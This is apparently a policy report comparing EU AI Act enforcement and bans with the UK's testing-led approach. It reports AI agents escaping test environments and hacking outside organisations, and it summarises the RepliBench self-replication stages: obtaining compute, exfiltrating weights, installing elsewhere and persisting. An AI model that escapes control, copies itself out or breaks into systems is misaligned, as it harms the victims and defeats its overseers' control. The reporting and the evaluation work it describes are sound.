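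European governments wanted AI developers of their own and feared that strict rules would leave European companies permanently behind American ones. Yet a ban confined to the most dangerous capabilities would have affected the American leaders first. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted in May 2026 that Europe had no frontier AI companies of its own. In February 2024, weeks after member states had approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that the talk of European champions had mainly helped American firms. The governments' concern made more sense for the future, since a company that hopes to catch up will eventually face the same ban.

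The objections to the first and last reasons seem strong for the capability to escape human control, but much weaker for knowledge of biology or computer security. A short list of banned capabilities would therefore have been easier to defend than a long one.

### How close the Commission's powers come to a ban

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after companies had to start complying with them. The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal talks, which the Commission calls a "first tool of choice", and can use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

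The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.

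The law calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to providers that breach their Article 55 duties, give the Commission misleading information or refuse it access to a model. Fines for the practices prohibited by Article 5 can reach 7% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million for failing to control the risks of its model and €1.4 billion for selling a banned social scoring system.

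If the AI Office tested a model and found that it could escape from an isolated computer, the Commission could ask the provider to withdraw it, which in practice would take it off the EU market. This comes close to a capability ban, but it would apply to a single model and only after an investigation. The provider could avoid withdrawal by offering safeguards, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. Another company could keep selling an equally capable model until the Commission took up its case too.

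Withdrawal also works only for products. European customers would lose access to the model, but its developer could keep using it in California, and withdrawal would not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

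The requests followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner of Anthropic's had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

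In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said that companies' claims about the dangers of their own products might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Act contains no such rule, and a provider may sell a dangerous model if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

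The companies answered the August requests. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen revealed this to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

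The Commission received replies on 24 November. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was planning formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or asked for a model to be withdrawn.

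Any case will have to settle whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Lawyers disagree about this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and signatories to the Code have promised to manage risks throughout its life. A Commission official offered a compromise in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under this reading, the EU could punish an escape but would have little power to inspect the laboratory beforehand. If the courts rejected it,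 the law might not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

Virkkunen maintains that the EU is "well equipped" to deal with such risks. The Commission's legal powers support her claim, since it can demand information, test a model and have it taken off the market. But it has had less information than those powers suggest. In May 2026, three months before the powers took effect, the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access, and it is building secure facilities for its own tests, but in November it was still asking the companies how many incidents had occurred.

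## How the EU promotes its prohibitions abroad

The bans in Article 5 apply to AI supplied or used in the EU. If an employer in Seoul or São Paulo reads emotions from its workers' webcams, only local law can stop it, and a European company may sell it the software. The EU could close this gap by persuading other governments to adopt the same bans, through channels such as its foreign policy on technology, agreements with partner countries, the G7 and the United Nations. In the main documents from these channels in 2025 and 2026, the EU asks for "trustworthy", "human-centric" or risk-based rules on AI but does not ask any country to copy Article 5. Some countries have still copied parts of it.

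### The International Digital Strategy

In June 2025, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief adopted a strategy for digital diplomacy, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*. It aims to help European technology companies compete, strengthen security, and shape global rules and standards. On AI, the Commission pledged to work for fair worldwide competition in trustworthy AI and to "promote the good governance of AI globally". Good governance could include bans, but the Commission did not name any.

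The strategy does not mention the AI Act either, although it names the EU's laws on online platforms, data protection and the security of connected products. The European Commission's promise to keep promoting its "regulatory approach and its underlying principles" appears in the part on platforms, not the part on AI. The Commission's list of planned actions likewise includes help for countries that want to adopt the EU's platform laws, while the AI entries cover research, joint testing with other countries' safety institutes, and work in the OECD and the G7.

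EU governments went a little further in November 2025, when they used the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on Advancing the International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) to ask the Commission to make sure that the EU would "spearhead the development and implementation of global human-centric and human rights-based standards", including for AI. Standards bodies are poorly suited to creating bans because they mostly write specifications for building and testing products. A technical standard can describe how accurate a facial recognition system should be, but it cannot easily express the view that police should not scan a crowd with it.

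The EU was previously more open about spreading its own rules. Ministers agreed in earlier conclusions that partnerships with other countries should "promote the key principles underpinning the EU regulatory framework", Agence Europe reported. According to an analysis on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade and development, the 2025 strategy puts more weight on secure infrastructure, such as undersea cables, and less on spreading EU regulation than the ministers' 2023 conclusions did.

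### Partnerships, trade agreements and EU membership

The EU has Digital Partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, under which ministers meet to agree joint projects. The Commission reviewed the first year of the EU's International Digital Strategy in a note to ministers, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2026). Ministers had discussed AI governance with these partners, but the results the Commission listed were projects on undersea cables, 6G networks and quantum research. The AI Office also has an arrangement with Singapore on AI safety. The EU's cooperation with other governments in this field consists mainly of sharing information and testing general-purpose models together.

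Trade agreements also do little to spread the EU's prohibitions. According to the Commission, the digital chapter of the EU's agreement with India will contribute to a "predictable, secure, and fair digital trade environment". Agreements meant to remove trade barriers usually use this kind of language, and a ban is a barrier that a government may have to justify to its partners. In such talks, the EU has a stronger interest in protecting its own right to ban a product than in asking India to ban it too.

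The EU can require other countries to adopt its bans only when they want to join. Candidates such as Ukraine, Moldova and Serbia must align their laws with all EU law before joining, which now includes the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. This method is powerful, but it works only on Europe's neighbours and may take many years.

### The G7

The G7 came closest to naming things that AI developers should not do. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders published principles and a code of conduct for companies building advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Under the principles, companies should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or enable criminal misuse.

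That resembles a red line but lacks most of what makes Article 5 enforceable. It names no particular practice, such as social scoring, and each company judges its own compliance. The rest of the voluntary code asks developers to find, assess and reduce risks. The EU and the UK both endorsed the text, so it is not evidence that the EU sought more bans than the UK. In the 2025 strategy, the Commission promised to keep working on the process and on the scheme for reporting how companies apply the code, but it proposed no firmer prohibitions.

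### The EU's statements to the United Nations

The EU has made two formal statements on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all UN members can discuss AI. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, delivered the first in New York on 25 September 2025, three days after Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines there. In the *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States* (2025), published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Braže welcomed the forum and a new scientific panel and offered to share the EU's experience of governing AI "through the AI Act and policy measures", but did not mention red lines or propose any bans.

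Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, gave the second statement when the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports participants from more than 170 countries. Viola said more about the dangers of AI than Braže had. He warned that AI could manipulate children and help attackers find weaknesses in power grids, and that competition could lead to a "race to the bottom".

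Viola told the UN that EU law "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable" (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). "Unacceptable" refers to the practices that Article 5 bans, so he was saying that the EU considers some uses of AI intolerable. But he did not say which ones, or suggest that other countries should ban them. He said the EU was "ready to share its experience" and to learn from others, and admitted that "we do not know everything".

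Viola also simplified the law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international rules on AI, describes four levels of risk in the AI Act. Companies also have transparency duties at the third level, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, though ordinary chatbots are not considered unacceptable.

The two statements differ mainly in that Braže named the AI Act while Viola described its structure without naming it. Both offered to share experience with any government that wanted it. Their caution may have been procedural, since the Dialogue hosts discussions and does not negotiate treaties, and both speakers represented the Commission as well as 27 governments. Still, the EU could have used either speech to say that it favoured an international ban on social scoring, as campaigners had done that same week in 2025, without needing anyone else to agree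 to a treaty.

### What the European Parliament asked for in 2026

The European Parliament wants a more active policy. In its resolution on AI and trade, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), it asks the Commission to promote the EU's approach as an international standard and the AI Act "as a benchmark" for safety and transparency. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's page of the same title (2026).

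Under one proposal, all countries would first agree on "a global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks". A smaller group that shares the EU's approach would then move faster towards stricter rules on safety, accountability and fundamental rights. The EU would help its partners pay for computing power and testing so that poorer countries could follow.

The resolution also contains several requests about trade:

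- Every future digital trade agreement should include cooperation on regulating AI.
- The agreements should preserve regulators' access to the technical information they need to enforce the AI Act.
- The World Trade Organization should set up a working group on AI.
- The Commission should propose tighter export controls on advanced AI that other countries could use for security, surveillance or defence.

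MEPs did not ask the Commission to seek foreign versions of the Article 5 bans, and they did not define the "most serious risks". They noted the UN Secretary-General's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but did not endorse it in this resolution. They also warned that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation.

Even so, two of the MEPs' requests could lead towards bans. The first is for export controls, which would address, at least for some surveillance systems, the complaint that companies may sell abroad what they cannot sell at home. The second is to base the global floor on several texts, including the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation is not binding, but a floor built on it would contain a red line on social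 scoring that most countries have accepted on paper. The Commission could cite this text without asking anyone to copy European law.

### The Brussels effect, step by step

EU rules can also spread without diplomacy, when other countries and companies adopt them in order to sell in the EU's large market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" and described it at length in a 2020 book. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains its two forms, using Guatemala as the example.

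Suppose a Guatemalan company makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in Spain. The software has to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Having paid to meet them, the company may sell the same version at home, where no such rules apply. This is the *de facto* effect, in which companies change their conduct but their country's law stays the same. The company now has higher costs than its local rivals, so it may lobby the Guatemalan government to impose the same requirements on them. If the government agrees, the result is the *de jure* effect, in which another state copies the EU's law.

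Bradford's theory explains the spread of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fairly well, but it is less convincing for bans. A company that meets the EU's requirements for recruitment software gets access to the EU market, but the EU offers nothing in return for giving up a banned product. A seller of emotion recognition software can stop selling it to EU employers and keep selling it elsewhere.

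The Brussels effect also depends on how expensive it is to offer different versions in different places. A cloud software company can often switch a feature off in the EU. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* says that US technology companies have already responded to other EU laws by changing only their European services. But a developer trains a large model once and sells it worldwide, so safety testing done for the EU benefits everyone. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for the EU's rules on frontier models than for most of its bans. The 2026 bans on generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material are a likely exception, because a company that trains its model to refuse such requests in Europe has little reason to remove the refusal elsewhere.

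The available figures do not show whether any company has stopped selling a product outside Europe because the AI Act bans it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the Act in their public disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) went further, reporting that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. A foreign headquarters does not prove that, because the Act applies to companies anywhere if they sell AI in the EU or if the output of their systems is used there. Companies can also easily mention a law in an annual report without changing what they sell.

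The theory has also attracted political criticism. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that Bradford's description of how rules spread has turned into a claim that Europe's rules deserve to spread, even though companies may comply only to avoid losing customers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, reports concerns that EU rules may not suit countries with different social norms, smaller economies and fewer regulators.

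The last of these concerns applies less to bans than to the rest of the AI Act. Supervising high-risk systems takes inspectors, technical standards and laboratories, whereas a legislature can ban social scoring in a paragraph. A government with few regulators might therefore find the bans the easiest part to copy, though it would still need staff to enforce them.

### Banned practices in South Korea, Brazil and Kazakhstan

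Three texts written since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 show how differently other countries have treated its bans.

South Korea's parliament passed the world's second comprehensive AI law on 26 December 2024, according to *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review of research on the Act. The law took effect in January 2026. Like the AI Act, it sets duties according to risk, with stricter rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending and health care. It also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage safety risks. But it has no counterpart to Article 5. It permits police to use facial recognition in criminal investigations under the conditions for high-impact AI, whereas the EU bans real-time use with narrow exceptions. Korean civil society groups had criticised the lack of any banned category.

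Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Most of the systems it prohibits correspond to those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. It bans AI intended to induce people to behave in ways that harm them or others, to exploit their vulnerabilities, or to predict crime from their personality or past behaviour. It bans social scoring only by public authorities, as the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did. The first version of the Brazilian bill, in 2023, also used the proposal's unusual phrase "subliminal techniques". Both details suggest that the drafters worked from the early EU text.

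The Brazilian bill is looser than Article 5 of the EU AI Act on live facial recognition in public places. It bans the practice, but its exceptions include carrying out arrest warrants, while EU police may not put everyone with an outstanding warrant on a watchlist. Senators also added autonomous weapons, which Article 5 does not cover, to the bill's list of prohibitions.

Kazakhstan's AI law, signed by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in November 2025, follows the structure of Article 5 more closely than the other two. It bans systems that manipulate people by subconscious means, exploit their vulnerabilities, score them by their social behaviour, or sort them by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. It also covers emotion recognition and live facial recognition in public places.

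Kazakhstan allows live facial recognition where other laws provide for it, so a government can create an exception by passing a law. The EU also leaves the decision to national law, but sets limits that national law cannot exceed. Kazakhstan's ban on emotion recognition covers more places than the EU's, which applies only at work and in education, but unlike the EU's, it has an exception for consent.

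### Has the EU exported its bans?

The argument that the EU has influenced bans abroad rests mainly on these legislative texts. Legislators in Brazil and Kazakhstan do not seem to have arrived independently at lists so similar to the EU's, with the same unusual items. The EU showed that a large economy could ban AI uses by law, supplied wording for others to adapt, and published long guidelines explaining it. Its officials may also have privately advised other governments on bans, since "sharing experience" could easily include that. Countries that join the EU will have to apply Article 5 in full.

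The argument that the EU has exported only its risk categories describes what its officials have asked for better than what other countries have adopted. In the documents they wrote for foreign governments, officials offered to share experience and made a general commitment to trustworthy AI, but did not ask for bans. South Korea and Japan are two of the EU's four Digital Partners. South Korea adopted a law based on levels of risk without the bans, and Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that bans nothing. Kazakhstan, which is not a Digital Partner, copied most of the EU's list of prohibitions. If EU diplomacy were spreading the prohibitions, its closest partners should have been the first to adopt them.

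The EU's restraint may be deliberate. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* warns of "regulatory imperialism", and a government that resents European pressure might still adopt a European idea voluntarily. But separate national bans do not create an international red line. Brazil's ban on social scoring would bind only public authorities, South Korea has none, and each country can widen its exceptions without consulting anyone. Governments would have to negotiate a common rule. The EU took part in such a negotiation at the Council of Europe, and in March 2026 the European Parliament approved joining the resulting convention, according to CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026). That treaty lets each country decide whether to ban any use of AI.

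## The United Kingdom's case for testing models before agreeing on limits

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its list of prohibited practices, the British government maintained that it was too early for new AI laws. Ministers wanted to find out what the most capable models could do before deciding what to require of their developers. They set up a state institute to test the models, and on 1 and 2 November 2023 they hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

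### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misused them or because the models did not act as people intended. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

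The governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration named risks from AI without forbidding anything. They "resolve" to cooperate, and their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and develop risk-based policies in their own countries. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control harmful capabilities. The declaration names no use or ability of AI that should be off limits and no level of danger at which a developer should stop, and it sets no penalty for ignoring it. The governments also accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. The EU could therefore endorse the declaration a month before its negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, and the UK could endorse it while planning no new law for the time being.

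On the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed testing. It included ten countries, but not China, along with the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. None committed to blocking a model that did badly. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later described the outcome in firmer terms, as an agreement to "state-led testing" before release.

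Some participants wanted to go further and suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" that the model had to pass before release. Supporters of behaviour bans ask for the same burden of proof today. Other participants wanted to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law, set limits on how often a system may fail, or require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They left all these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

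The summit also started a scientific report. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, and the countries at Bletchley agreed to support the project, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records. Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the report, which was to summarise existing research without recommending policy. It could therefore describe how well scientists understood a danger but could not advise governments to ban anything.

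About 100 experts worked on the full report, published in January 2025, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, calls the report the first authoritative shared understanding of the subject.

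### Why the government put testing before law

The government gave its reasons in a March 2023 white paper, a speech by Sunak a week before the summit, and a February 2024 response to public comments on the white paper.

Part of the United Kingdom's argument was that scientists knew too little about AI to agree on limits yet. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) asked how Britain could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it. But experts disagreed about whether loss of control would ever happen, and developers did not always know what their models could become capable of.

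Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of the science "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), pointing to years of research explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. His answer is better suited to familiar harms such as biased recruitment software than to frontier models, whose developers were also unsure what they could do. The EU was able to ban social scoring without knowing what the next model could do. Not knowing how dangerous something is can also be a reason for caution. Sunak himself said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if the unlikely risks came true, and the proposal for gates would have put the burden of the uncertainty on developers.

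Ministers also thought an early law would regulate the wrong things. The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), argues that risk depends mainly on how people use AI. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses little danger, but the same chatbot giving medical advice could hurt someone, so rules aimed at the technology would burden harmless uses. The government therefore asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields, but did not make the principles legally binding. The government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) added that premature rules could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation.

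This argument supports regulating uses, as the EU does in Article 5. It is not a reason to avoid banning a use that is unacceptable in every setting. The government answered in the white paper that existing laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety already covered many harmful uses, although it admitted there were gaps.

In its 2024 paper, the government weakened its own case for general-purpose models. It imagined an accountancy firm buying a recruitment tool that a British supplier had built on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against a candidate because the model learned from biased employment records. The law would usually hold the firm responsible, although it cannot correct the model. The government concluded that such models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit and that binding duties on their developers might work better.

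According to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, a House of Lords committee found that several regulators, including the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, had nobody working full-time on AI governance. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that some businesses wanted clearer rules and more oversight than Sunak was offering. The government itself suggested a way to keep rules from going out of date, using thresholds based on computing power and tested abilities that it could adjust as the technology changed.

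In 2024, British ministers expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable AI models, but they chose to wait for evidence about which measures worked. The AI Safety Institute's tests were supposed to supply that evidence. Ministers did not rule out hard limits, and they left open whether it might sometimes be right to pause the development of a particular system.

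The weakness lay in the conditions ministers set for legislating. They wanted to be satisfied that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and confident that new duties would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. They set no date and did not say what test result would count as enough evidence. A government could accept every warning from its testers and still conclude that the conditions had not been met. The promised update on duties for developers was due by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office in July.

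Finally, the government wanted rival powers and companies to take part. Sunak defended inviting China by saying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and he said that companies had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. Neither he nor the government's papers stated outright that binding terms would have driven anyone away. But the voluntary approach suited this aim, since a government could endorse the declaration without changing any law and a company could share a model without accepting a regulator.

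The drawback of this approach was that participants agreed to little. China endorsed the general declaration but did not join the agreement on testing. The British government conceded in 2024 that competition between companies was intense, that their commercial interests might not match the public good, and that voluntary governance would become much harder as more firms built highly capable systems. The EU's experience also suggests that binding rules need not drive companies away, since most of the leading American developers signed its Code of Practice. Nobody has shown that China would have accepted a binding text in 2023, so the British argument is more convincing about governments than about companies.

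### How the institute tests a model

Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute during the summit by turning a temporary taskforce into a permanent body. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, if it still needed the money. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and its priorities changed.

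The institute depends on developers for access because the government gave it no legal power to demand a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper, describes it as "not a regulator". Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government asked them to do the same for the institute. At Bletchley the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain's gains from this arrangement include access to Claude Mythos Preview before the European Commission had any.

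The founding paper lists four subjects for testing:

- whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or run a disinformation campaign
- its effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy
- how well its safeguards withstand attack
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

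Suppose a company gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Testers might first ask it a large set of questions about biology or hacking and mark the answers automatically. Specialists would then question it at length and try to get around its refusals. In some studies the institute compares people who have the model's help with people who do not, because a model can answer questions about a dangerous subject well without making a novice any more capable. Testers can also give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets unaided.

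Some of this work needs a government, because checking whether a model's advice on a weapon is accurate may require secret information that companies cannot normally see. The institute can draw on the security services for this. Sunak also wanted state testing because he thought companies should not be "marking their own homework".

The results go first to the people who can act on them. The founding paper promised to share findings with ministers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public, but only as "appropriate". In an answer to the House of Lords in March 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the institute worked particularly closely with the UK's security partners on national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also has formal agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts. The institute has good reasons not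 to publish a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company fixed the problems the testers found.

The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model that tests badly. It does not declare models safe or unsafe, partly because its founders doubted that available methods could support such a verdict, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. If testers found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, they would discuss safeguards with the developer and alert the parts of government that manage AI risks. The developer might retrain the model, block certain requests or delay the launch, but it could also disagree and release the model anyway. The European Commission, by contrast, can now have a model withdrawn.

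### A published test of self-replication

The institute has published some of its methods and results. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the institute tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, the ability that many campaigners most want to ban.

RepliBench splits a model's ability to replicate itself into four stages: obtaining resources such as money or computing power, copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems, installing itself on a new computer, and staying running there for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks for these stages, grouped them into 20 families with easier and harder versions, and tested five leading models on them.

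Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best, succeeding more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and steal model parameters when security was simple. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to set up copies that would survive for long. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, but that they were improving fast.

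Testing the stages separately is safer than asking a model to escape, but the researchers must then judge what the scores mean together. If a model passed each of the four stages half the time, and success at one stage did not affect the next, it would complete all four only about 6% of the time. A person who helped with the identity checks could raise that figure considerably. The tested models are also several generations old now, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones.

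*RepliBench* fits the British plan well, because anyone drafting a rule on self-replication would need such measurements. But the government attached no consequence to any score, so nothing would have happened under British law if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed all 20 task families.

### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on the first day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China's leaders were not among them, but the 16 companies that made separate promises included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The argument for voluntary terms had some success here, because companies from rival countries accepted the same text.

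Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. The UK government announced that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and publish the thresholds before the French summit in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations signed later.

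The companies' promise at Seoul not to develop a model above a risk threshold comes closer to a red line than anything in the Bletchley declaration, but it is not a ban. The law firm Freshfields points out that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Signatories of the EU's later Code of Practice also set their own limits, though they must justify them to the AI Office. The UK government had claimed in a press release at Bletchley that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. At Seoul it left the most important part of that judgement to them. The commitments carry no penalty, and outsiders rely on what each company publishes to find out whether it has kept them.

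Governments had also promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for severe risks, and their ministers planned to discuss proposals at the French summit. The OECD surveyed experts on such thresholds and described the survey in its article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. By then Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published their own thresholds. But the Paris declaration of February 2025, which the UK declined to sign, contained no common threshold.

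Governments made progress on reporting and testing but did not replace the companies' separate limits with a shared one. Companies, many of them Seoul signatories, sent the OECD their first reports on how they follow the G7's code of conduct, Rachovitsa notes, although they wrote those reports themselves. Several countries founded institutes like Britain's, and in 2024 these institutes formed an international network. The network has run joint tests, and the British institute now coordinates it.

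## From the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute but changed its name and narrowed its stated purpose. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025, three days after the UK declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit.

### Why the UK did not sign in Paris

In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact summarised the Paris declaration as committing governments to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The EU signed it. China also signed, but the United States did not, and its Vice-President, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

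On the day, Downing Street cited concerns about "opportunity and security" and the text's lack of "practical clarity" (Lloyd, Hughes and Landi, 2025). Two weeks later, Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security (Parallel Parliament). In March, another minister, Feryal Clark, said that British negotiators had tried to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security, and that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce.

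Kyle's announcement three days later makes the complaint about security easy to believe. The complaint about governance is harder to assess because ministers did not say in these answers which passages were unclear or what they had proposed instead. The Bletchley declaration had also let each country choose its own approach, and the UK had been content with that.

Some observers suspected that the UK wanted to side with the United States when it refused to sign the declaration. Alex Norris, a government minister, denied that the UK was simply following the US, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). Full Fact argued that the refusal undermined British credibility. However, the refusal is weak evidence of the UK's position on red lines, because the declaration set out aims and did not prohibit anything.

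### What the new name changed

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists studying the most serious risks and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He also linked security to economic growth, arguing that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

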